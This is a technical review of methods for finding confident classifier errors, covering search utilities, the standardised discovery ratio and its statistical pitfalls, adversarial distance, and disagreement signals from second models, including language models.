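Bansal and Weld's method, Greedy-conf, is a greedy search that uses estimated probabilities of error. It first groups the pool by confidence score and then by features, using k-means. Each input's probability of error starts at one minus the classifier's confidence, so an input with a score of 0.9 starts at 0.1. At each step, the method estimates how much coverage each remaining input would add if it were an error, multiplies this by the input's probability of error, and queries the input with the largest result.

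After each answer, it updates the probabilities for the whole group:

$$\varphi_{t+1}(x) = \frac{\lambda\,\varphi_0(x) + N_t(\text{errors in the group of } x)}{\lambda + N_t(\text{queries in the group of } x)}.$$

Here $\varphi_0(x)$ is the starting probability, and λ sets how many queries' worth of evidence it counts for. With λ = 1 and a starting probability of 0.1, one error in one query raises the estimate to 0.55, and one correct prediction lowers it to 0.05.

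Suppose the first query in the original example, with a similarity of 0.9, finds a white dog. The expected gain from another white animal is then 0.55 × 0.09 = 0.05, compared with 0.1 × 2.97 = 0.30 for an animal in a costume. If the first query finds a white cat instead, the expected gains are 0.18 and 0.37. Greedy-conf therefore tries the costumes next whichever answer it gets first.

The answer does matter if the groups are looser. With a within-group similarity of 0.5, another white animal has an expected gain of 0.25 after the first error, compared with 0.19 for an animal in a costume. Greedy-conf then keeps choosing white animals and begins to map the blind spot, as Bansal and Weld intended.

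They tested the search on their four reconstructed datasets. The bandit in the table is the version they adapted to their own utility.

| Dataset | Average gain in utility over the bandit | Average share of the informed greedy benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity of film sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cat and dog photos | 46% | 48% |

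The last column averages 60.9%, the figure in Bansal and Weld's abstract. The gains over the bandit are not very surprising, because Lakkaraju's group designed the bandit to maximise the number of errors found. As Bansal and Weld say, that also explains why it did worse than most-uncertain search on the coverage utility.

Greedy-conf benefits from using the confidence scores. A version that gave every input the same starting probability did worse on all four datasets. Most-uncertain search is the more important baseline because it also uses the scores, but needs no groups or similarity function and takes far less computation. Bansal and Weld report that Greedy-conf beat it on all four datasets.

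### Did it really beat most-uncertain search?

Maurer and Bennette found the opposite. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each of the four test sets that Bansal and Weld published, and gave both searches 100 queries per sample. Most-uncertain search had higher coverage utility on all four datasets and also found more errors.

Their explanation is that the utility rewards finding errors near inputs with high confidence, which is different from finding errors that themselves have high confidence. The formula supports this. The confidence of an error affects only one term of the sum, the one for the error's own coverage. In the original example, if the first white dog's score were 0.66 instead of 0.9, finding it would be worth

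$$0.66 + 0.9 \times (3 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.1) = 3.45.$$

With a score of 0.99, it would be worth 3.78, less than 10% more. But a calibrated classifier is wrong on 34% of its predictions at 0.66 and on only 1% at 0.99. Checking the first photo therefore has an expected utility of 1.17, and checking the second has an expected utility of 0.04.

The other confidence weights make little difference either. Every score in the pool is between 0.65 and 1, so the most confident input has only about one and a half times the weight of the least confident. The number of inputs an error covers matters much more. If low-scoring inputs are scattered across the feature space, most-uncertain search can find many errors and cover a large area without selecting for coverage. Maurer and Bennette point out that inputs with similar scores need not be in the same region.

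This explains why most-uncertain search could win but not why it lost in the original experiments. The two set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Bansal and Weld | Maurer and Bennette |
|---|---|---|
| Data searched | Test sets of up to 5,000 inputs | Samples of 1,000 inputs |
| Queries | 50 in the plotted photo results | 100 |
| Repeated samples | None mentioned | 1,000 per dataset |
| Text classifier | Logistic regression on single words | The same |
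| Photo classifier | Two convolutional and three linear layers | Eight convolutional and two linear layers |
| Critical class for photos | Dog | Cat, by their description |
| Features for the search | Words or pixels, reduced to fewer dimensions | Words or pixels, reduced by singular value decomposition |
| Value of σ | Not reported | Not reported |

The smaller samples and larger budget probably don't explain the reversal, because both should have favored Greedy-conf. When most-uncertain search checks 100 of 1,000 inputs, it goes further above the threshold than when it checks 50 from a larger set, so it should find errors less often. Greedy-conf has more answers to learn from. The photo classifiers can't be the whole explanation either, because the results also reversed on the three text datasets, where both teams used the same kind of classifier.

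Chance might have affected the original results if they came from single runs. But if Greedy-conf and most-uncertain search were equally good, Greedy-conf would win on all four datasets only one time in 16, and less often if most-uncertain search were better.

Differences in how the teams measured similarity are a more likely cause. With a small σ, the utility is close to a count of errors, which favours a search that finds many of them. With a larger σ, a few errors from different areas can score higher than a greater number from the same area. The same σ would also have a different effect if the teams scaled their features differently. A fair test would run both searches on the same features with a range of σ values.

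For now, Maurer and Bennette's result is the stronger evidence because it rests on so many samples. They had a reason to look for weaknesses in the coverage utility, though, since they were proposing a replacement. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, which they wrote with a colleague in 2020, provides some further support from 1,000 runs on each of three image datasets. The coverage search and most-uncertain search both scored well on the coverage utility by finding many errors with fairly low confidence. The coverage search didn't spread its queries more widely than the other methods did.

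More recent work on models of computer code also suggests that choosing inputs for variety alone is a poor way to find errors. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gave each method 200 labels. On the task of recognising duplicated code, random sampling found 80 failures, and two methods designed for variety found about as many. The best of the methods designed to find failures found 126. The comparison counted every failure equally, so the methods designed for variety could still have found more kinds of failure.

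A search can also address the two aims in separate steps. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a method that chooses test scenarios in batches. It first shortlists the scenarios whose results would be most informative, then keeps only those with a predicted severity above a threshold. It groups these into one cluster for each place in the batch and tests the scenario nearest the centre of each cluster.

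## Does the search find more errors than the confidence scores predict?

Lakkaraju et al. and Bansal and Weld value different sets of errors, but both reward any error above the confidence threshold. Maurer and Bennette object that many of these errors are unsurprising, since even a calibrated classifier is wrong on up to 35% of predictions with confidence just above 0.65. A sensible user already plans for errors at the rate the scores predict, for example by having a second person review those predictions. Maurer and Bennette think a search should instead look for cases where the classifier is wrong more often than its scores predict, because users can't plan for those errors.

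### The standardised discovery ratio

Their measure, the standardised discovery ratio (SDR), divides the number of errors found by the number that the confidence scores predict. If S is the set of errors among the queried inputs Q, and $c_q$ is the confidence score of input q, then

$$\text{SDR} = \frac{|S|}{\sum_{q \in Q} (1 - c_q)}.$$

Suppose one user makes 50 queries at a confidence of 0.70 and finds 15 errors. The scores predicted 50 × 0.30 = 15, so the SDR is 1. Another user makes 50 queries at 0.90 and finds 10 errors where the scores predicted 5, so the SDR is 2. The first search found more errors, but only the second found more than the scores predicted.

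An SDR of 2 could still be due to chance. If each of the 50 predictions had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, ten or more errors would occur about 2.5% of the time. That calculation assumes the user chose all 50 inputs before seeing any labels, but an adaptive search uses earlier labels to choose later inputs.

The ratio is also imprecise. Medical statisticians use the same quantity, under the name observed/expected ratio, to check models that predict illness. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* gives a sample-size formula that one can rearrange into the standard error of its logarithm:

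$$\text{SE}(\ln \text{SDR}) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \varphi}{N\varphi}},$$

where N is the number of inputs and φ the true error rate. With ten errors in 50 queries, the standard error is 0.28 and the 95% confidence interval for the SDR runs from about 1.15 to 3.5. For the search at 0.70, it runs from 0.65 to 1.53, so the true error rate there could be 46% instead of the predicted 30%.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends reporting the ratio with a confidence interval and, ideally, for key subgroups too. An overall SDR can hide a blind spot in one subgroup. If 25 queries among white animals find five errors and 25 among other animals find none, all at 0.90 confidence, the overall SDR is 1, but the SDR for white animals is 2.

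### The facility-location utility

Maurer and Bennette did not give their search the SDR as its utility. They adapted a standard planning problem, in which a company chooses sites for new warehouses so that the warehouses earn a lot and customers live close to one. Errors take the place of warehouses and the inputs in the pool X take the place of customers:

$$W(Q) = \sum_{q \in S} \log\frac{1}{1 - c_q} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in X} \min_{q \in S} d(x, q).$$

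Here n is the number of inputs in the pool and d is the distance between two inputs' features. The first sum gives each error a reward that increases with its confidence score, from 1.2 at 0.70 to 2.3 at 0.90 and 4.6 at 0.99. The second term subtracts the average distance from an input to the nearest error found so far, which favors spreading the search out.

The facility-location utility rewards similar errors much more than Bansal and Weld's coverage utility does. In the earlier example, the first misclassified white dog added 3.69 to coverage and the second added only 0.09. Under the facility-location utility, a second white dog at 0.90 confidence shortens hardly any distances but still adds the full reward of 2.3. Finding an error in a new area adds a modest bonus. If the pool has 1,000 photos and a new error cuts the distance for 100 of them from 5 to 1, the average distance falls by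 0.4, which is worth about as much as finding an error at 0.90 confidence instead of 0.85. The balance between the two terms depends on the scale of the features, and Maurer and Bennette suggest in their preprint that users could rescale the terms to suit their priorities.

To choose the next query, the method needs each input's probability of being an error. It begins with one minus the confidence score. Once the oracle has reported at least one error and one correct prediction, the method fits a logistic regression to all the labels so far:

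$$\hat\varphi(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 c_x + \beta_1 x_1 + \cdots + \beta_p x_p)}},$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_p$ are the input's features. The method refits the βs after every answer and picks the input with the highest expected utility. If the first few errors are all pale animals, the coefficient for paleness rises, and so do the estimates for pale animals the user hasn't checked yet. Unlike the bandit and the coverage search, this needs no clusters.

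A logistic regression can only raise or lower the odds of an error steadily as each feature increases. If the classifier fails on very small and very large animals but not on medium ones, the regression can't represent that using size alone. The regression is also unreliable at the start. With one error, one correct prediction and several features, some set of βs almost always separates the two labels perfectly, and an ordinary fit then pushes most estimates towards 0 or 1. Maurer and Bennette acknowledge that their method learns slowly when the budget is small.

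### Does the utility favour overconfident predictions?

Maurer and Bennette say that the reward steers the search towards the predictions on which the classifier is most overconfident. This is only partly true. For a calibrated classifier, the expected reward from checking an input with confidence c is

$$(1 - c)\,\log\frac{1}{1 - c},$$

which peaks at c = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and falls from there.

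| Confidence | Reward for an error | Expected reward if calibrated | Expected reward if errors are twice as common as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.05 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Every input in the pool has a confidence above 0.65. If we ignore distance, the search therefore starts just above that threshold, where Maurer and Bennette said errors are least surprising. A calibrated prediction at 0.65 has a higher expected reward (0.37) than a prediction at 0.95 that is wrong twice as often as its score implies (0.30).

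The logarithm causes this. Without it, the reward would be 1/(1 − c), and the expected reward would be the actual error rate divided by the predicted one. For a calibrated classifier, that ratio is 1 at every confidence level, so the search would favor only points where the classifier is overconfident. Maurer and Bennette took the logarithm to avoid encouraging a search for extremely rare errors on a limited budget. Their concern is reasonable, because a single error found at confidence 0.999 would otherwise earn a reward of 1,000.

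A more basic problem is that the distance term uses the nearest error found so far, so it has no value until the search finds one. The user has to decide how to handle the term until then, and the choice affects which inputs the search checks first. Suppose the user sets W to zero at the start, and the average distance from any first error to the rest of the pool would be 3. Finding an error at 0.90 confidence would then change the utility by 2.3 − 3 = −0.7. Because the first error would lower the utility, the search would start with the inputs least likely to be errors. It would check an input at 0.90, with an expected change of −0.07, before one at 0.65, with an expected change of −0.68. Leaving out the distance term until the first error avoids this.

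### What did the experiments find?

Maurer and Bennette ran four searches on the datasets that Bansal and Weld published. The samples, budget and classifiers were the same as in their test of the coverage search.

| Dataset | Where the classifier was most overconfident | SDR of the four searches |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity of film sentences | Just above 0.65 | Similar |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Just above 0.65 | Similar |
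| Amazon reviews | Near 0.9 | Facility-location search usually highest |
| Cat and dog photos | Several peaks, mostly at higher scores | Facility-location search usually highest |

On the photos, the facility-location search had a median SDR 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit and most-uncertain searches. These gains are useful if they hold up, but they come from medians over 1,000 runs. A user runs the search once, and luck could easily produce a difference as large as the 20% gain over the coverage search.

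On the two film datasets, most-uncertain search beat the facility-location search on the facility-location search's own utility. Maurer and Bennette had criticized the coverage search for the same kind of result. For their own search, they say that the utility is working correctly, because the classifiers were most overconfident near the threshold. But most-uncertain search would also tend to do well on this utility with a perfectly calibrated classifier, since the expected reward would still be highest near the threshold. Its success on these datasets is therefore poor evidence that the utility tracks overconfidence.

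Bennette and colleagues tested the search again in 2021 on three small classifiers. They ran each search 100 times, each time querying 50 of 250 inputs. On the film sentences, where the classifier was barely overconfident about the critical class, the facility-location search and random sampling both had an SDR below 1. On a dataset of speech sounds, the facility-location search was slow to find its first error but then reached an SDR of about 2, while random sampling, the bandit and the coverage search stayed around 1. The speech result is better evidence for the method than the photo result, because it suggests that the logistic model learned something from the labels that random sampling could not use.

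The slow start is odd, however. The speech classifier was overconfident at low scores, so more than 35% of the predictions just above the threshold should have been wrong. A search that started there should have found an error within three queries on average. Perhaps the software's starting value for the distance term sent the search towards higher scores.

### When can one compare two SDRs?

The SDR is modelled on the standardised mortality ratio, which divides a hospital's deaths by the number expected given its patients' risks, and it has the same weakness. *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios* explains that two hospitals can treat every type of patient equally well and still get different ratios because they admit different proportions of each type. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* adds that people have long known this and largely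 ignored it in practice.

Two searches can have different SDRs just because they query different confidence scores. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 40% of its predictions at 0.70 confidence and on 30% at 0.90. Random queries then have an expected SDR of 1.33 (40% / 30%) at 0.70 and 3 (30% / 10%) at 0.90, though neither search has found a blind spot or learned from any label.

This could explain part of the photo result. Most-uncertain search stays near the threshold, while the photo classifier was more overconfident at higher scores. Any search that checked higher-scoring inputs would have gained an advantage, even if it chose among them at random. Maurer and Bennette's comparison included no random search, so it can't separate this advantage from the benefit of choosing inputs well.

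An SDR of 1 is also the wrong baseline if the classifier is overconfident across the whole pool. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* tested a classifier on grey photos of faces after training it to label colour ones as male or female. The bandit, the coverage search and most-uncertain search all found nearly twice as many errors as the scores predicted, but so did random sampling, so the high SDRs were due to the classifier's overconfidence. On the cat and dog photos, after the researchers had corrected the scores with temperature scaling, the same four methods had SDRs close to 1. The study didn't include the facility-location search, so we don't know whether its advantage on the photos would remain after the correction.

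A fairer test would compare each search with random queries at the same confidence scores. If a search finds ten errors in 50 queries at 0.90 and random queries at 0.90 also find ten, correcting the scores would help the user more than the search does.

### Does a high SDR prove overconfidence?

*Harnessing Adversarial Distances* includes a theorem for inputs drawn independently and at random from the evaluation data. If the expected SDR is greater than 1, then at some confidence level the classifier is right less often than its score implies.

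The proof assumes the opposite, that predictions with confidence c are right with a probability of at least c, for every c. Each queried input then has a probability of at most $1 - c_q$ of being an error. The paper goes on to replace the expected ratio with a ratio of two expected values, which are not generally equal. But one can repair this step by treating the scores of the drawn inputs as given, so that only the numerator is random:

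$$\mathbb{E}[\text{SDR} \mid c_1, \dots, c_B] = \frac{\sum_{i} P(\text{error} \mid c_i)}{\sum_{i}(1 - c_i)} \le 1.$$

The average over all possible draws is still at most 1, which contradicts the assumption that the expected SDR is greater than 1. The repaired proof works for any sample size, whereas the printed theorem requires a "sufficiently large" sample.

The paper acknowledges that a search almost certainly violates the assumption of random, independent draws, but says that an SDR above 1 still suggests overconfidence. Whether it does depends on what "overconfidence" means. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 "cat" predictions at 0.95 are errors, 40 of them white dogs, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated at this score. But a user who finds and checks only the white dogs gets 40 errors where the scores predicted two, an SDR of 20.

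The theorem does not apply here because it requires the queried inputs to have the same error rate as all inputs with the same score, and the search is designed to pick inputs for which the rates differ. This classifier is not overconfident by Maurer and Bennette's definition, which compares confidence with accuracy across all predictions at a given score, but the user has still found the kind of weakness that a search is meant to find.

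*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls this problem grouping loss. In the paper's example, a calibrated model gives a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer, and 60% of them have it. But everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, compared with only 20% of the other half. Under squared error, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among people with the same score, which is 0.4² = 0.16 here. A search that checked only the 20% half would find that 80% of the "cancer" predictions were wrong, compared with a predicted 40%, for an SDR of 2.

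The true probabilities are unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the inputs at each confidence level into regions and compare the regions' error rates. This gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, because differences within a region remain hidden. They tested 15 image models on 30,000 pictures of objects in unusual forms, such as paintings, toys and origami, and found substantial grouping loss in most of the models. One network, ConvNeXt, was strongly overconfident in one part of the data and underconfident in another, even after a correction had made it calibrated on average. On ordinary photos, they found little or no grouping loss. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on topics missing from its training but not on familiar ones. A search therefore has the best chance of finding more errors than the confidence scores predict when the user's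 data differ from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same measure to the confidence scores of large language models.

### Can choosing queries inflate the ratio?

A search can push the expected SDR above 1 even without any blind spots. Suppose a calibrated classifier makes independent errors, and a user has two queries. The user checks an input at 0.65 first. If it is an error, the user checks one at 0.99, which adds almost nothing to the predicted number of errors. If it is correct, the user checks another at 0.65. The expected SDR is

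$$0.35 \times \frac{1.01}{0.36} + 0.65 \times \frac{0.35}{0.70} \approx 1.31.$$

The user has biased the ratio by keeping it high after a hit and making it less low after a miss. The difference between errors found and errors predicted doesn't have this bias, since its expected value in the example is zero. The bias should be much smaller over 50 queries, but it is a reason to report the difference as well as the ratio.

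A user can judge a search's result by comparing it with simulated searches. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) describes a method that scans labelled data for the subgroup in which a classifier's predictions are most biased. Some subgroup will always look bad by chance, so the method uses a parametric bootstrap, which generates artificial data from the model's own probabilities to show what chance alone would produce. To apply this to a search, a user could mark each input in the pool as an error with probability 1 − c, run the search on these simulated labels, and repeat the process 1,000 times. If only ten of the simulated searches reach the real search's SDR, the scores are probably wrong for at least some of the inputs.

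Another approach works while the search is under way. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, point out that the usual tests of calibration are valid only if the evaluation period is fixed in advance. They use e-values instead, which stay valid if the user stops early. One can think of an e-value as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the forecasts at fair odds. In the search with 50 queries at 0.90, the gambler might bet that the true error rate is 20%. Each error then doubles the stake (0.20/0.10) and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.80/0.90. After ten errors and 40 correct predictions, the gambler has

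$$2^{10} \times \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{40} \approx 9.2$$

times the original stake. If no queried input had more than a 10% chance of being wrong given everything the user knew beforehand, the probability of ever reaching that amount would be at most 1/9.2, or about 11%. This is weaker evidence than the 2.5% for inputs fixed in advance, but it allows the user to choose each query after seeing the previous labels.

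*Bet on Features* (2026) develops a similar test for forecasts of quantiles, such as the level that tomorrow's demand has a 90% chance of staying below. Its bets depend on the features of each case, so it can detect errors that cancel out on average. But it may have no power to detect these errors if the tester can't see the features that reveal them.

### Are expected errors worth finding?

*Harnessing Adversarial Distances* argues that a search that finds errors only at the rate the confidence scores predict reveals no more about a model's weaknesses than random search, because random queries from the same range of scores would find as many. This is a good argument against using a complicated search, but the errors it finds still have some value.

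Suppose a calibrated model labels 1,000 scans "healthy" with a confidence of 0.97. About 30 of those patients have a tumour that the model missed, but the scores don't identify which ones. Checking scans at random would have an expected SDR of only 1, but it would find about one missed tumour per 33 scans, and each find could save a life.

The SDR can also rank two searches in the wrong order for such a user. If every missed tumour does the same harm and all the errors would otherwise go unnoticed, finding the 15 errors at 0.70 is more useful than finding the ten at 0.90, but the SDR is higher for the search at 0.90.

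Maurer and Bennette would answer that a hospital should already be handling the predictions at 0.70 with more care. This is often true, so the search threshold should be the score at which that extra care stops. If the hospital sends every scan below 0.80 to a second radiologist, for example, that review should catch many of the errors at 0.70, and the search should cover only the scans above 0.80. To decide which of those patients to call back, the hospital needs the count of errors, which measures the harm that the search could prevent. The SDR measures how far the scores understate the risk, so the hospital needs it to decide whether 0.80 is a safe place to stop the review.

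## Which signals besides the confidence score point to confident errors?

The bandit, coverage and facility-location searches use the oracle's answers to locate errors, so they have little information to guide the first queries. A user with a small labeling budget needs a signal that is available before the first query and that separates right from wrong predictions when their confidence scores are the same.

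### How much must an input change before its label does?

*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) proposes adversarial distance as a signal of confident errors. If you keep altering a photo that a classifier has labelled "cat", the label eventually changes. Adversarial distance compares how much alteration the photo needed with how much is usual for photos with the same confidence score.

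To find a small alteration, they use the Boundary Attack, which needs only the classifier's labels. It starts from a version of the photo so noisy that the label has already changed. It then takes small random steps that bring the photo closer to the original without restoring the old label. If A(M, x) is the resulting version of photo x for classifier M, then

$$\text{AdvDist}(x) = \text{MAE}\big(x, A(M, x)\big) - F(c_x),$$

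where MAE is the average absolute difference between the pixels of the two versions and $c_x$ is the confidence score. F(c) is the difference one would expect at confidence c. The researchers estimate it by fitting a smooth curve through the differences for all the photos, which requires no true labels. The search then queries the photos in order, starting with the lowest adversarial distance.

Suppose a photo with a score of 0.70 needs an average change of 2 brightness levels before its label changes, and 2 is typical at that score. Another photo, with a score of 0.97, needs a change of 4 where 9 is typical. Subtracting the typical change from the needed change gives adversarial distances of 0 and −5, so the search checks the second photo first, even though its label was harder to change. Without the subtraction, the search would probably favour low scores, much as most-uncertain search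 does.

We can expect errors among high-confidence predictions that are easy to change, because classifiers partly rely on fragile features. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti cite Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that image classifiers use patterns that predict the label well but have little to do with how people recognise the object. Small alterations to the image easily destroy these patterns. If a high confidence score depends on them, it is probably too high, and the predicted label should be unusually easy to change.

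One photo from their experiment fits this account. The classifier labeled a dog "cat", and a tool that marks the influential parts of a photo highlighted a pale hand. After the alteration, the classifier changed its label to "dog", and the tool highlighted the dog's dark nose.

This is a single picture chosen as an illustration, but it suggests a limit. A small change can correct the prediction only if the classifier has learned something about noses. If it used only colour, a white dog and a white cat with the same score would need about the same change, and adversarial distance wouldn't distinguish them. The method should therefore work better when the classifier gives the right evidence too little weight than when it doesn't use that evidence at all.

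### Did adversarial distance find surprising errors?

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti tested the search on the cat and dog photos, the grey faces and a set of footwear photos. They overfitted the footwear classifier, which separated shoes from other footwear, by training it for 75 passes through the data when 25 were enough. They corrected all three classifiers' scores with temperature scaling on validation data. For each dataset, they then drew 1,000 random pools of 2,000 photos and gave each search 50 queries per pool.

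On the cat and dog photos, where the corrected classifier showed very little overconfidence, adversarial distance had an SDR of about 4 after 20 queries. Its SDR was still above 2 after 50 queries, while those of the other four methods stayed near 1. Adversarial distance also had the highest SDR on the other two datasets.

The photos that adversarial distance selected had confidence scores similar to those of randomly selected photos, but the classifier got more of them wrong. The difference therefore doesn't come from selecting scores at which the classifier was more overconfident. Adversarial distance seems to have picked out a subgroup whose scores were too high, even though scores were about right on average.

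The 1,000 runs make the averages precise for these three classifiers, but they are little evidence of how well the method would work on a fourth. Most-uncertain search and the coverage search found more errors in total than adversarial distance did, so adversarial distance is better suited to finding surprising errors than to finding as many errors as possible.

The fall in the SDR on the cat and dog photos is steeper than it looks. Suppose it was 2.2 after 50 queries and the average confidence of the queried photos stayed the same throughout. The SDR of the last 30 queries alone would then be

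$$\frac{50 \times 2.2 - 20 \times 4}{30} = 1,$$

so those queries would have found errors only as often as the scores predicted. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti suggest using adversarial distance first and then training a model on the errors it finds. The facility-location search would be a natural partner, since it learns from labels but is slow to find its first error. This combination is still only a suggestion.

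### Do searches need a reward for variety?

The same experiment bears on Bansal and Weld's worry that a search will keep returning similar errors. It measured the spread of a set of queries Q over the pool X as

$$\text{spread}(Q) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \min_{q \in Q} d(x, q),$$

the average distance from a photo in the pool to the nearest queried photo. A lower value means that the queries cover the pool better. All five searches had similar values, including the coverage search, which is designed to spread out. Bennette and colleagues concluded in 2021 that rewarding diversity may not matter in practice.

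The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The distance was calculated from the photos' pixels, reduced to fewer dimensions, and two white dogs in different poses can have very different pixels. The queries chosen by adversarial distance were as spread out as those from any other search, yet most of the errors among them in the cat and dog photos involved light fur or a light background.

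The formula also counts every queried photo, including those that weren't errors, whereas Bansal and Weld's criticism was about similar errors. The result does show that no search got stuck in one small region of the pixel space within 50 queries. A bandit with more queries, or one that has already found a group with many errors, could still get stuck.

### Can the method work without images?

The Boundary Attack was designed for images. In the same 2021 paper, Bennette and colleagues replaced it with an attack that works on any numerical features. They generate 50,000 artificial inputs that cover the range of each feature and record the black-box classifier's confidence on each input. They then train a neural network to reproduce these scores. Since the user has access to the network's internals, they can calculate which small change to each feature would move its score the most. The attack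 repeats such changes until the black-box classifier gives a different label.

The test used the same 100 runs per dataset as the facility-location search. The three classifiers were support vector machines, a standard type of small classifier, and each was trained on data with a planted bias.

| Data | Where the classifier was overconfident | SDR of adversarial distance | SDR of the other searches |
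|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | Hardly anywhere | About 1 | Below 1 |
| Speech sounds | At low scores | About 2 from early on | About 1, except the facility-location search, which later reached 2 |
| Yeast | At high scores | Highest, but falling | Above 1 |

The speech result is the most useful because adversarial distance reached an SDR of 2 without first learning from errors. The yeast result is less reliable than 100 runs would normally make it. The test set had only 490 items, so any two pools of 250 shared more than half their items on average.

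The test conditions also made it easy for a substitute to approximate the classifier. The substitute explained 99% of the variation in the classifier's scores on the speech and yeast data and 86% on the film sentences, which the researchers had reduced to ten numbers each. They expect the substitute to do worse with more features, and they left out categorical features because it is unclear what counts as a small change to a category. They also did not test classifiers with defences against adversarial attacks.

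Both versions need many extra calls to the classifier. If the Boundary Attack took 1,000 steps per photo, with one call per step, choosing 50 queries from 2,000 photos would take two million calls. The 2021 version needs 50,000 calls to train the substitute, plus more to check each altered input, and it assumes no limit on calls. A user who has only stored labels and scores cannot make these calls, and a customer who pays for each prediction might find it cheaper to buy more labels.

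*TRUST* (2025) describes a score that is computed by changing an input to fit its predicted class better, then comparing the network's internal features for the two versions. This needs even more access because it uses the network's internal values and, in practice, its gradients. It therefore doesn't work on a black box.

### Comparing the classifier with a second network

A user can avoid extra calls to the classifier by comparing its labels on the original inputs with another network's output. *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Dong, Zhang and Demartini, 2020) uses ResNet50, a network already trained on a large photo collection. The method uses ResNet50's internal features to sort the test photos into as many clusters as there are classes. With cats and dogs, this gives two clusters, which should roughly match the two animals. The first candidate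 errors are the photos whose cluster doesn't match the classifier's label.

The oracle labels these candidates, starting with the photos that fit least clearly into either cluster. ResNet50 then trains on those labels and labels the remaining photos. The photos it labels differently from the classifier become the next candidates, and this repeats until the labeling budget runs out. In later rounds, the labeling order also depends on the network's uncertainty, the labels of similar photos and the training loss.

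The test used 5,000 cat and dog photos and a five-layer classifier trained without black cats, with "dog" as the critical class. With a perfect oracle, the method found more errors than the bandit, the coverage search, most-uncertain search and three simpler baselines. It ran in 3.5 seconds, compared with 7.3 for the coverage search and 36.2 for the bandit.

Unusually, Dong and colleagues test oracles that make mistakes. With 30% of the answers wrong, they report that their method found about 320 errors and the coverage search found fewer than 200. But they don't say whether these totals include correct predictions that the oracle wrongly called errors, which would be common at that rate. In another test, they collected several noisy answers per photo, so the budget covered only a third as many photos. Their method then did worse with fewer than 100 queries, because the network had too few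 correct examples to learn from.

The paper also claims better performance at higher confidence thresholds, but its reported accuracy rose from 81% at a threshold of 0.65 to 85% at 0.75, then fell to 68% at 0.85 and 40% at 0.95. The method may therefore be weakest on the most confident errors.

The method needs the photos, the classifier's stored labels and scores, and a second network that the user can train. Much of the method's advantage comes from that network. ResNet50 had already been trained on many kinds of cats and dogs, while the classifier's training data included no black cats. A user with such a good second network might simply replace the classifier. The search makes more sense when someone else controls the classifier, or when the second network has different strengths but is no better overall.

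### Can a second language model spot confident errors?

The same idea works for language models. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprised a second model is by the first model's answer. The second model reads the question and the answer but doesn't write anything. If the answer consists of T tokens (words or parts of words), and $p_v$ is the probability that the second model gives to each token after reading everything before it, the measure is

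$$\text{CMP} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(t)\Big).$$

For a one-token answer, CMP is one divided by the probability the second model assigns to that answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a CMP of 2, and a probability of 0.01 gives a CMP of 100. In the paper's example, one model confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second model assigns that answer a low probability.

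The tests used seven models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, CMP averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. With the best pair of models, CMP reached 0.90, while the first model's uncertainty was no better than chance.

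The next table compares CMP with other signals that need no labels. It covers pairs of models whose accuracies differ by more than five percentage points.

| Signal | MMLU | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise (CMP) | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Second model's uncertainty while reading | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
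| Whether the two models' answers differ | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Variation among the first model's own answers | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

On every task, comparing the two models' answers worked better than CMP. Gorbett and Jana prefer CMP because it avoids generating a second answer, which matters when answers are long. For a classifier with fixed labels, the second answer is only a word or two, so the saving is small. Comparing labels also works with a second model that returns only text, whereas CMP needs that model's token probabilities. Both methods can use the first model's stored outputs.

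These numbers have two limitations. They cover all errors, including ones the first model was unsure about, while a search pool contains only confident predictions. The second model was also at least as accurate as the first in every pair. In one pair with almost equal accuracy, CMP had an AUROC of 0.42 on the trivia questions, which is worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

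### Errors that a model repeats every time

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that are closer to the ones in a search pool. The researchers asked a language model the same question 16 times, with some randomness in all but one of the answers. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. In two model families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

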